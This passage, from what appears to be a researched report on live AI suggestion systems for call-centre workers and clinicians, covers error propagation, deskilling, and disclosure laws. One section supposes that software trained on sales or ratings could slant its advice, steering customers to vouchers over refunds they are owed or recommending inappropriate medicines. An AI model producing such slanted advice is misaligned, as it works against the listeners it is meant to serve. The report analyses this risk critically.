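A pass-through rate can overstate the harm suggestions do, because some speakers would have given the same wrong answer unaided. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured this in spoken conversation. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients voiced by a language model. A suggestion system followed each conversation and listed likely diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to consider. The doctor could see the list in 140 randomly chosen consultations. In the other 120, the system still produced diagnoses but did not show them to the doctor.

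The software's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where doctors could see it, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of them (57%). When the suggestion was hidden, doctors made the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 cases (40%). Doctors would therefore probably have made most of the errors they appeared to copy even without seeing the suggestion. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, showing the wrong suggestion raised agreement with it by 17 percentage points, but the margin of error ran from a 3-point decrease to a 37-point increase.

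Doctors also agreed with correct suggestions more often when they could see them, in 73 of 89 cases (82%) compared with 47 of 73 (64%). Of the 102 first diagnoses that agreed with a visible suggestion, 29 (28%) were wrong. The share was 29% when suggestions were hidden. Seeing the list seems to have made doctors more likely to agree with the software whether it was right or wrong, so their agreement was no better a sign of a correct diagnosis than when the list was hidden. They still benefited overall because the software was right more often than not. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the correct one was among them in about 75% of consultations with the software and 62% without it.

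Cusacovich and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases, so the software was probably wrong more often than it would be in an ordinary clinic. One of them is affiliated with the company that makes the software. In an exploratory analysis, the suggestions helped most in the hardest cases, but in the easiest quarter doctors did slightly worse with them than without them. This is what one would expect if doctors who already know the answer gain little from a suggestion but can still be misled by it.

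### What changes when a person passes the advice on

A wrong suggestion rarely reaches the listener in the form the speaker saw. Suppose the AI shows a shop worker a card saying that refunds "usually" arrive in five working days, with a link to a policy last updated nine months ago. He tells the customer, "You'll have your money by Friday." She hears a firm promise from someone who works for the shop. She can't tell that the card said "usually", that the policy is nine months old, or that he learned of the rule a few seconds ago. Written drafts keep more of the wording, but a speaker who shortens one may well cut the qualifications first. This is inferred from how people talk and what each party can see; the trials of live suggestions have not measured how often it happens.

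A human voice may also make the advice more convincing. The listener can reasonably assume that the speaker understands her case and knows the rules, and that both kinds of knowledge support the answer, but only one does if the speaker has just read out the card. The size of this effect is uncertain, since people in some experiments gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm.

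A speaker can also improve advice when relaying it. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers from scratch, edited AI drafts of others directly, and revised the rest by telling the AI what to change. The drafts were generally accurate, and much of the editing adapted generic answers to the hospital's practice and its patients' expectations. A speaker can make the same kind of correction when he knows, for instance, that the shop's courier doesn't collect on Mondays. Giving the AI instructions took less effort than editing directly, but it introduced new errors. A speaker who clicks "make this shorter" therefore has new machine text to check before sending it.

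Once a listener has accepted a wrong answer, the rest of the conversation builds on it. If a parent hears that a child has a stomach bug, the next questions will be about fluids and rest, and the symptoms that point to diabetes may never come up. Alibaba's call-centre speakers follow set decision paths from the problem to the permitted remedies, so a chat that begins with the wrong diagnosis may continue down the wrong path even though each later step is correct.

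The listener might still notice that something is wrong and say so. But when Alibaba's speakers used suggestions, customers wrote shorter messages even after the software had finished its part and the speaker was carrying out and confirming the remedy. That leaves customers fewer chances to mention a fact that contradicts the diagnosis.

Speakers also find it hard to take back a firm answer. Carter writes that doing so takes patience and energy and damages credibility, and that many workers who have to do it begin to doubt everything the system suggests. A speaker who notices a mistake two minutes later therefore has a reason not to correct it.

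### One mistake in many conversations

A shared suggestion system can put the same wrong card on every screen, whereas speakers without one make different mistakes when they are unsure of a rule. One remembers a refund period of fourteen days, another thirty, and a third looks it up. At the time of the Alibaba trial, customers asked for about 400,000 after-sales chats a day. If a wrong rule came up in 1% of them and speakers used it 19.1% of the time, it would reach about 760 people a day. Over the four days that the document lags behind the policy in Carter's example, the total would pass 3,000, or nearly 6,000 at the adoption rate of the weakest fifth of speakers.

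The average number of errors need not be higher than it would be without the software. What changes is how they are distributed. Suppose a company handles n chats a day, each with a probability p of containing a wrong answer, and let ρ be the correlation between errors in any two chats. The variance of the daily number of wrong answers is:

variance = np(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 400,000 chats a day and an average of 760 wrong answers, independent errors would have a standard deviation of about 28, so nearly every day would have between 700 and 820 errors. A correlation of 0.001 between errors would raise the standard deviation to about 550. The company would then have many days with few errors and some with well over a thousand, and a sample of chats from an ordinary week would give it little warning of a bad day.

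Correlation also weakens the informal checks that people use. A customer who doubts an answer may call again, hoping to reach someone better informed. If the second speaker reads the same card, the customer hears the same wrong answer and takes it as confirmation. A speaker who asks a colleague has the same problem. Supervisors may be misled too. They tend to notice a worker whose answers differ from everyone else's, but that worker may be the only one who remembers the new rule.

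Some errors concentrate on particular listeners. If speech recognition works poorly for a caller's accent, as it often did at the call centre that Qin and colleagues studied, that caller will probably have the same problem on every call, whichever speaker answers. An average error rate of 2% could then mean that a small group of callers is affected nearly every time and most callers almost never are.

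One advantage of shared errors is that a deployer can correct them all at once. If a hundred workers each misremember a rule, a manager has to find and retrain each of them, whereas updating one outdated document corrects the next card on every screen. With a good log, the deployer can also identify the customers who heard the old rule. Carter says companies tend to notice this kind of drift only when complaints rise or a quality review finds it.

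### Accurate advice with a slant

A suggestion can be accurate and still work against the listener. Suppose the card in the refund call says, "Offer a voucher worth 110% of the purchase price." The shop does offer that voucher, but the card omits that the customer is entitled to her money back. A speaker who checks the card against the policy will find nothing wrong with it, so he will probably use it as readily as any other suggestion. In that case, w equals r in the formula, and his check removes none of the slant.

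Advice can become slanted without anyone intending it, because a vendor that trains its software on successful conversations has to decide what counts as success. If success means sales, the software will favour replies that come before a purchase. If it means short calls, the software will favour replies that end the conversation, whether or not they solve the problem. If it means high ratings, the software will favour agreeable answers. At Penda's clinics, patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards, so software tuned to keep patients content could have learned to recommend such medicines. The software in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study learned from the best agents' chats. At a company that ranks its agents by sales, software trained this way would pass on sales pressure.

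Experiments with writing assistants provide the closest evidence on whether people notice and resist slant. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to argue one side. The assistant's side affected both the opinions that independent judges found in the posts and the opinions that the writers reported in a survey afterwards.

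Later experiments covered more serious topics. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, published in its final version in *Science Advances* in March 2026, describes two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing in schools and voting rights for people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the AI's position, and most were unaware of its influence. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the team had warned people about the bias both before and after the task, but their attitudes still shifted.

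People can be influenced in this way even when they judge every suggestion carefully. *Reactive Writers* (2026) studied people writing with an opinionated assistant and found that they accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. They also rewrote its ideas in their own tone and added their own experiences, which made the AI's framing part of their own reasoning. The study does not establish cause and effect, but it convincingly explains why checking each suggestion separately gives little protection. Similarly, the speaker with the voucher card can reject the voucher if he thinks it is a bad offer, but he sees no card for the refund.

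The length of a suggestion may also matter. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of single-word suggestions, cites earlier research in which longer suggestions, up to a paragraph, had more influence on the opinions people expressed. Suggestion systems usually supply whole sentences.

The participants in these experiments were expressing personal opinions on public questions, while a speaker represents an employer and may have no opinion about vouchers. The shift in private attitudes may therefore be smaller at work, or absent. It may equally be larger, because a speaker sees the same slant hundreds of times a week and the participants saw it once. The change in what people write is enough to harm the listener, whatever the writers privately believe. The change in belief matters for oversight, because a speaker who has come to think that vouchers are better for customers will no longer see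 anything to correct.

Slanted suggestions, like wrong ones, are correlated across users. A card slanted toward vouchers affects the customers of every salesperson who sees it, not just those of one salesperson who happens to prefer vouchers. Science News similarly notes that a biased model could sway the opinion of a whole population if enough people used it.

### Wrong answers that return as training data

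Many suggestion systems, including those at Alibaba and in the American study, learn from past conversations. Once speakers start using suggestions, the records of their conversations include the software's own words. A wrong reply that a speaker sent with one click then looks like an answer that a human chose to give. If the company trains the next version on those records, that version may repeat the error.

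Whether errors then grow or shrink depends on how well speakers filter them and on which conversations the company keeps. Suppose the company trains only on suggestions that speakers used, and the new version makes errors at the rate they appear in its training data. The odds of an error (wrong suggestions divided by right ones) are then multiplied by w/r in each round. With Alibaba's two rates, that ratio is 0.84, so even a weak human filter would gradually reduce the share of errors, from 10% to 8.5% after one round and 7.2% after two.

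The result changes if the company keeps only conversations that ended well. Let k be the probability that it keeps a wrong answer divided by the probability that it keeps a right one. The odds of an error are then multiplied by k × w/r, so errors spread when k exceeds r/w, which is 1.19 with the same figures. For example, if the company keeps 30% of right answers, errors spread if it keeps more than about 36% of wrong ones. That could easily happen when it selects by customer ratings, since customers may rate a wrongly promised refund higher than a correct refusal.

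Real systems are more complicated because companies add new documents, correct known mistakes and train on replies that speakers wrote themselves. The Alibaba rates also have all the weaknesses of the match data. The calculation still shows that a modest preference for pleasing answers can cancel the benefit of a weak human filter.

A related problem arises when a vendor treats each suggestion that a speaker used as a good example and each one he ignored as a bad example. Under the earlier assumptions, a used suggestion has an 8.5% chance of being wrong and an ignored one has a 10.4% chance. These labels carry almost no information about whether the advice was right, so software that learns from them will mostly learn what speakers find convenient to send. The problem categories that speakers record at the end of a chat have the same weakness if speakers simply confirm the software's diagnosis.

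Errors in the archive can also affect the software meant to catch them. The checker that Chen and colleagues built evaluates a new draft partly by comparing it with up to five earlier replies from clinicians to similar messages. This brought its assessments closer to a doctor's, partly because past replies show undocumented local practice. But the archive came from months when clinicians were already using AI drafts, though they used so few that the effect on the comparison was probably small. If most replies began as AI drafts, and doctors missed errors as often as they did in Biro and colleagues' simulation, the checker would be comparing new drafts with earlier replies that contained the same errors.

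## What happens to the speaker's own skill

Speakers may learn from the suggestions, or they may stop practising and get worse. Results collected while speakers are using the software can't show which is happening. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, beginners with suggestions reached a level of output in two months that took others eight to ten months. They may have learned the job much faster, or they may have been passing on answers they could not have produced themselves. The researchers avoid the term "learning curve" for this reason.

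Measuring a speaker's own skill requires testing her without the software, because her results can improve while she uses it even if she has learned nothing. She has learned from the software if, without it, she does better than she would have after the same months of ordinary work. She has lost skill if she does worse without it than she did before she started using it. A beginner has no earlier level to fall from, so the fair comparison is with beginners who trained without the software. If she does worse than they do, she never developed the skill.

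Deployers rarely know what happens to a speaker's own skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that usage records are far better at showing people applying skills they already have than at showing them forming new ones. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale.

### When the suggestions stopped

The software in the American study sometimes failed for a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer's load test crashed it. The share of chats without suggestions, normally 30% to 40%, rose to almost 100%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the vendor's reports of its largest outages to see how speakers worked without help.

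Chats during outages were roughly 15% to 25% shorter than chats before speakers got access to the software. Speakers who lost it a month after getting it were not much faster than before they had it, but those who lost it after three months were. The gain also varied with how closely speakers had followed suggestions in their first month. Those who followed them closely became faster even during outages, while those who often departed from them did not, however long they had had access.

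Brynjolfsson and colleagues think speakers learn by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacts. For instance, a speaker who never recaps the problem may not discover that customers like recaps. The alternative was a weekly coaching session on a few conversations, and managers often used it just to tell speakers to cut their handling time.

This is the best evidence that people can learn from live suggestions, but it is fragile. The estimates are noisy, and the reduction in chat length was larger during outages than when the software worked (10% to 15%). Learning alone can't easily explain that, so the chats during outages were probably different. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that outages were rare and not necessarily random. Some outages didn't affect everyone, so some speakers may still have had suggestions. Speakers who followed the suggestions closely may be people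 who pick up any new method quickly. The study has few observations beyond five months of access, so it can't show what happens after years.

The researchers measured only chat duration because they had no resolution data for individual chats. A shorter chat could mean that the speaker had learned to ask better diagnostic questions or had stopped asking diagnostic questions altogether.

The setting may also have protected speakers' skills, because the software made no suggestions in about a third of chats and speakers kept practising without it. A newer system that drafts an answer to everything would remove that practice. The comparison requires chats from before a speaker had access, so it can't measure learning among people who had suggestions from their first day.

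### More fluent and more alike

Access to suggestions also changed how speakers wrote. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had Google's Gemini model score the messages on two five-point scales, one for how easy they were to understand and one for how much they read like a native American English speaker's. Scores were already high, with the middle half of speakers between about 4.3 and 4.7 on both scales. They rose after speakers got access, and rose more in the Philippines than in the United States.

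To compare speakers' writing more broadly, the researchers turned the text of their chats into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning. For two vectors a and b, the similarity is:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

A score of 1 means the two texts have the same meaning by this measure, and 0 means they are unrelated. Before speakers had access to the AI, their chats from different months scored about 0.67 against each other, which is a rough practical ceiling. The similarity between high- and low-skill speakers' chats was 0.55 without AI and 0.61 with it, a rise of about half the distance to that ceiling. Low-skill speakers' writing changed more, which is consistent with their picking up the habits of the best speakers.

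But these scores cover the messages speakers sent, including those the software drafted. If strong and weak speakers send the same drafts, their text will become more alike even if nobody learns anything. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that changes in what customers ask about could also contribute. Scoring only messages written while the software was down would be a better test of what speakers had learned.

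Whatever its cause, the convergence may make oversight harder. A supervisor may notice from a clumsy or hesitant reply that a speaker is unsure of the answer, but loses that clue when a beginner's messages read like an expert's.

### Doctors working without their usual software

The main evidence that experienced professionals lose skill after using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for growths. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and they then used it on some days but not others.

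The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after the change. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). This was a fall of six percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The average number of advanced adenomas found per patient did not change.

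The centres' workload also grew that winter. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), said the extra workload, rather than the AI, might have been responsible.

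Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower share than they had found unaided before it was introduced, although a review of 20 randomised trials had found that such software raises detection by about eight percentage points. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline. They suggest that regular exposure to AI lowers doctors' unaided performance, which would make the software look more useful in trials than it is.

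In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues found no such loss (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using similar software. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
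|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with the software, but once it was removed, their results, adjusted for differences between patients, were about the same as at the start. They had apparently neither learned from it nor lost skill. The experienced doctors could still have lost a little skill, since the margin of error allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

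Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after removing the software, whereas the Polish study tested doctors who were still using it on other days. The Polish decline may therefore be temporary. Perhaps those doctors could still recognise an adenoma but had become used to searching less carefully. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the software was on.

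There is little other evidence on doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in the Polish study. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI performed better later, but they looked back at the records of only six doctors.

A speaker whose software fails for an hour is in much the same position as the Polish doctors on a day without AI. The software company's speakers got faster during outages, but the outage analysis did not measure what they missed. A customer can repeat a point that the speaker overlooked, which is a safeguard that colonoscopy lacks, but this helps only if the customer knows that the point matters.

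### Beginners who learn with AI

For people still learning, the question is whether they develop the skill at all. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library that none of them had used. They had 35 minutes and were told to work as fast as they could. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the entire solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

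The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, and did not finish significantly sooner. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without, a slightly larger gap. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill most relevant to catching a wrong suggestion. Programmers typically ran into three errors during the tasks without AI and one with it. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned how the library worked by fixing those errors.

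How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Seven people who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors averaged 65% on the quiz, while four who had the AI write all the code averaged 39%. The groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so the approach may not have caused the difference. People who typed out the AI's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it. Similarly, speakers who read an AI's suggestion aloud from a card may learn no more than those who click "send" on it.

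Live suggestions could impair learning more than this assistant did, because the programmers had to think about what to ask it. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with tools that offer help unprompted, as most suggestion systems do. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people asked for AI help more often when they had to give up less to get it. Those who asked did worse once the help was removed, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

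On the other hand, unaided practice probably teaches less in conversation than in programming, so a beginner loses less by skipping it. Faulty code often produces an error message at once, while a speaker who gives the wrong refund period may never find out. The programming study also lasted only about an hour and tested people minutes later, and its participants had no need to use the library again.

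Classroom research shows how much the design of the help can matter. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* describes a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Some pupils practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot. Others used a version that, according to Knowledge at Wharton, drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. A third group had no AI. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the trial ran over four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023.

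KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17% worse on a later test. Pupils with a version that gave hints solved 127% more practice problems and did no better or worse on the test, so the guardrails prevented the harm but did not raise test scores.

A card that gives the full wording resembles the ordinary chatbot, and a card that only names the relevant policy resembles the hint version. The comparison is loose because pupils practise to learn, while a speaker is trying to help a customer. A deployer might reasonably accept that speakers learn more slowly if customers get better answers now.

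Some evidence comes from teachers, whose work is closer to a speaker's. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, a draft study released in June 2026, found the most harm among pupils whose teachers were already weaker, according to FutureEd. Alp Sungu, the lead author, suspects that teachers were delegating work to the AI. The finding is about the quality of the teaching that pupils received, and doesn't show that teachers had become worse at working alone. In the Tutor CoPilot trial, by contrast, pupils of lower-rated tutors seemed to gain most.

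The speakers who followed suggestions most closely seemed to learn most, while programmers who relied heavily on the AI to write or fix their code did poorly on the quiz. This difference is still puzzling, but it may come from what each group had to learn. A speaker can learn a good opening question by copying one and seeing it work, but finding faults takes practice. Suggestions might therefore teach speakers to handle common problems quickly and politely without teaching them to recognise an unusual case. This is conjecture, since neither study tested both abilities.

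People also differ in what they do with the same help. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Programmers who showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except those linked to elite competition teams. Two programmers can produce equally good work with AI but have very different skills, which only unaided work would reveal.

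### Less knowledge to check against

A speaker can reject an outdated card only if he knows or suspects that the rule has changed. So giving him extra time, or making him answer before the card opens, will help him little unless he has learned the job.

A call centre can lose this knowledge even if no individual speaker gets worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of contact-centre workers leave each year. If leavers were a random selection of staff and every recruit started with suggestions, the share of staff who had ever done the job without suggestions would fall to 40% after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. Long-serving workers probably leave less often, so the real decline would be slower. A trial held soon after the software is introduced mostly tests speakers who learned the job without it, so it may overstate how well their replacements will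 catch errors.

Experts' growing reliance on suggestions could also affect the software. In the American study, speakers with more than a year's experience at first followed 30% of suggestions and the newest followed 37%, but the gap closed within five months. When an expert sends a suggested reply instead of writing one, the vendor loses a possible new example for training the next version. This matters most for new problems, such as an unfamiliar fault caused by an update to the company's product, because someone has to work out the fix before the system can learn it from past chats.

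Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of such a decline during their study. Speakers who joined later, and so started with a newer version of the software, gained about as much in their first month as earlier ones had. Gaps in the system's suggestions may have helped too, because experts still had to write some replies themselves. The speakers' bonuses, an estimated 20% to 40% of their take-home pay, usually depended on chats per hour and resolution rates, so an expert who spent longer on an original answer could lose money. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether companies should pay workers for providing training data.

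## What the listener is told, and how it affects trust

If the speaker misses a wrong suggestion, only the listener is left in the conversation to question it, but she usually doesn't know that the speaker is getting suggestions. In tests by psychologists, most people didn't notice that someone else was choosing a speaker's words unless they had been warned.

### People who speak someone else's words

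In the late 1970s, Stanley Milgram trained people to repeat words that he sent to a hidden earpiece. He called such a person a "cyranoid", after Cyrano de Bergerac, who in Edmond Rostand's play tells a handsomer man how to woo the woman they both love. In one pilot, teachers interviewed 11- and 12-year-old children whose answers Milgram supplied. *A truly human interface* (Corti and Gillespie, 2015) reports that the teachers accepted the interviews as genuine. *The Body That Speaks* (Gillespie and Corti, 2016) explains that, with practice, people can repeat speech about a quarter of a second behind its source.

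Corti and Gillespie adapted Milgram's method by having a person speak words supplied by a chatbot, and called the combination an "echoborg". In the experiment closest to ordinary life, they told 41 people that they would chat for ten minutes with another participant. For 21 of them, the chatbot's replies appeared on a screen. The other 20 sat opposite a woman who spoke the replies aloud. In interviews afterwards, before the researcher had mentioned computers, 14 of the 21 said they felt they had been talking to a machine, compared with 3 of the 20 who met the woman.

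She was not very convincing as a person, though. Fifteen of the 20 suspected that she was acting or following a script, and people felt less comfortable with her than with the screen (3.4 out of 10 compared with 5.5). Some guessed that the study was about shyness, or about a disability such as autism. The chatbots of 2015 often gave odd answers, and people attributed them to something about the woman. A customer who gets a strange answer from a call-centre worker may likewise blame the worker without considering the software.

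A warning helped only in some conditions. In another experiment, Corti and Gillespie told 58 people that their partner was either passing on a chatbot's words or pretending to be a chatbot. The words always came from the chatbot, but 22 of the 28 people who met a person decided that she was pretending, compared with 11 of the 30 who read the words on a screen. When people instead questioned a chatbot and a human side by side, knowing that one was a machine, all 21 who did so by text correctly picked the human, as did 18 of the 20 who heard two women voice the replies.

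The women in these experiments could not choose their words, while a speaker at work can rephrase or reject a suggestion. Current models also write far better than the chatbots of 2015. Both differences should make AI help harder to notice than it was in the laboratory, so a listener is unlikely to find out unless someone tells her.

### Suggested replies, suspicion and trust

Suggested replies can make a conversation warmer. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) had 219 pairs of people discuss a policy question by text. In some pairs both people could use short suggested replies, in others only one could, and in the rest neither could. About one message in seven came from a suggestion. The suggestions sped up the conversation and made its language more positive. People also felt closer to partners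 who used suggestions and rated those partners as more cooperative.

By contrast, the more people suspected their partner of using suggested replies, the less cooperative they found that partner and the less close they felt. The researchers did not assign suspicion at random, so some people may have suspected a partner because they already disliked the conversation.

People are also bad at guessing whether AI wrote something. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) asked 4,600 people to tell AI-written personal profiles from human ones, and they did little better than chance. Listeners will therefore often suspect workers of using AI when they wrote every word themselves. Something similar probably happened at the meal-delivery company that Zhang and Narayandas studied, where customers whom a chatbot had just failed to help distrusted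 a human who replied quickly.

Later experiments kept the words the same and changed only what people believed about who wrote them. In nine studies with 6,282 people, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025, *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*) gave participants AI-written replies to their own emotional experiences. People found the replies more empathic and supportive when they were labelled as written by a human. Some people who saw the "human" label still suspected that AI had helped, and they rated the replies lower. A caller who guesses that a sympathetic worker is reading from a card is in a similar position.

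The drop can be small when the listener wants information more than sympathy. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 1,400 patients at Duke University's health system for *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*. The patients slightly preferred the AI's replies to those of human clinicians. Telling them that AI was the author lowered satisfaction by only about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and most were satisfied whichever author they were told about. However, they were judging imagined cases rather than messages about their own illness.

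*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on people, including professors, analysts and managers, who disclose that they used AI at work. Disclosure lowered trust in every experiment, regardless of how the researchers worded it or whether it was voluntary. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI.

The peer-support service Koko had a similar experience, although its evidence is much weaker. In January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, wrote on Twitter that about 4,000 people had received messages that volunteers composed with GPT-3's help. Recipients rated these messages higher than purely human ones, but according to Morris the effect disappeared once people learned how the messages had been written. Koko published no controlled comparison, and many people objected that the users had not agreed to an experiment.

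None of these studies tested the effect of telling callers during a live conversation that the worker had suggestions on screen. The studies are good evidence that disclosure reduces trust, but a poor guide to how much it would reduce trust in a refund call.

### Arguments over telling the listener

A customer who knew a shop worker was reading from a card could ask where the rule is written down, or mention that she has already used the lamp. Opponents of disclosure reply that companies have always given workers scripts and manuals without announcing them. But someone at the company approved those scripts in advance, whereas the worker may be the first person to read the sentence the AI puts on the card.

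A listener who knows about the software may not catch more mistakes. In *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents*, Corti and Gillespie found that people tried harder to clear up misunderstandings when they believed they were talking to a human. A customer who thinks software is behind the answers might give up on explaining her case. The speaker could counter this by asking her, when telling her about the software, to say so if anything doesn't fit.

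Deployers can also argue that they have nothing to disclose, because speakers make the final choice and so the words are their own. This is persuasive when speakers actually choose the words, as when a tutor simplifies a suggested question for a child she has been watching. It is much less persuasive at Alibaba, where speakers decided within seconds and seldom edited the suggestions they used. The argument's strength depends on how well speakers check the suggestions, which few deployers have measured.

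The fall in trust is a more serious objection to disclosure, because listeners may discount good advice. A caller giving chest compressions should not have to wonder about software, and few people would want a dispatcher to spend even five seconds on a notice. The objection is weaker in an ordinary service call. If a customer would trust an answer less after learning where it came from, her trust rests partly on a mistake. Deployers who don't disclose also risk losing more trust if customers find out, although many may calculate that none ever will. This is a reason for a general rule, since a company that discloses voluntarily accepts a loss of trust that its silent competitors avoid.

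In routine service conversations, a short notice at the start and a truthful answer to anyone who asks seem worthwhile despite the modest drawbacks. The notice is more a sign of respect for the listener than a protection, because she still can't tell which answers the AI suggested or whether the speaker checked them.

### Laws on disclosing AI

Most disclosure laws cover AI that talks to people directly, so they don't apply to a system that the listener never interacts with. The exceptions depend on what the software does or on the kind of work.

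| Law | What triggers disclosure | Does it reach a suggestion system? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | An AI system meant to interact directly with people | Probably not, since the system interacts with the speaker |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(3) | Software that infers emotions from biometric data, such as the voice | Yes, if it reads the caller's mood from her voice |
| Utah's AI disclosure law | Generative AI that converses with a consumer with little or no human oversight | Probably not |
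| Maine's chatbot law | A chatbot that a consumer could mistake for a human | No |
| California's AB 3030 | An AI-generated message about a patient's clinical information | Only if no licensed provider has reviewed the message |
| Texas's SB 1188 | A health practitioner's use of AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment | Yes |
| Illinois's therapy law | AI support for a therapist that involves recording or transcribing the session | Yes, and the client must consent in writing |

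The EU's two duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Under them, a call centre doesn't have to tell a customer that software is writing the worker's answers, but it must tell her if the software also infers from her voice that she is angry. That duty doesn't cover software that infers her mood only from the words of a chat, because chat text isn't biometric data.

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, comes closest to settling whether human review removes the need to disclose AI use. It applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' practices that use generative AI to produce written or spoken messages about a patient's clinical information. Each message must include a statement that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. The rule doesn't cover appointment reminders, bills, or messages that a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed.

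The exemption gives clinics a good reason to have a clinician read every draft, but it applies even if she misses the draft's mistakes. If the doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation had worked at a Californian clinic, the faulty drafts they read and failed to correct would have needed no disclaimer. The exemption also depends on who is speaking. On a plain reading, it covers a nurse who checks an AI-drafted answer about test results and reads it to a patient, but not an unlicensed receptionist who reads out the same answer.

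Texas took the opposite approach and does not let human review replace disclosure. Practitioners must review the records that AI creates and also tell patients that they use it for diagnosis. A Texas clinic using a tool like Penda's would therefore have to disclose it, even though the patient hears only the clinician.

The Keep Call Centers in America Act, which Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced in July 2025, is the proposal outside health care most likely to change what American callers are told. It would require call centres to tell callers where the worker is and whether the centre uses AI. Depending on its definitions, this duty could cover any use of AI in a call, including suggestion systems, or only calls in which the caller is talking to AI.

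### Lawsuits over software that listens to calls

Callers in California have also challenged these systems under the California Invasion of Privacy Act. The state Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690 (Caballero)* (2026) explains that the legislature passed the act in 1967 against wiretapping and eavesdropping, and that people can sue under it themselves. Section 631 prohibits unauthorised interception of communications in transit, and section 632 prohibits recording or eavesdropping on a confidential conversation without everyone's consent. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes how plaintiffs now apply both sections to AI products.

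*Ambriz v. Google* concerns Google's Cloud Contact Center AI, which includes a suggestion system. According to the National Law Review, the product can answer a call itself and then, once a human takes over, give the worker a live transcript, relevant articles, step-by-step guidance and "smart replies". Misael Ambriz, who had called Verizon, claimed that Google was wiretapping the call.

The claim depends on whether Google counts as a third party, because a company can't wiretap its own conversation with a customer. One view is that a vendor is an extension of that company, like a tape recorder on the worker's desk. The other is that a vendor becomes an eavesdropper if it could use the call for its own purposes, such as training its models.

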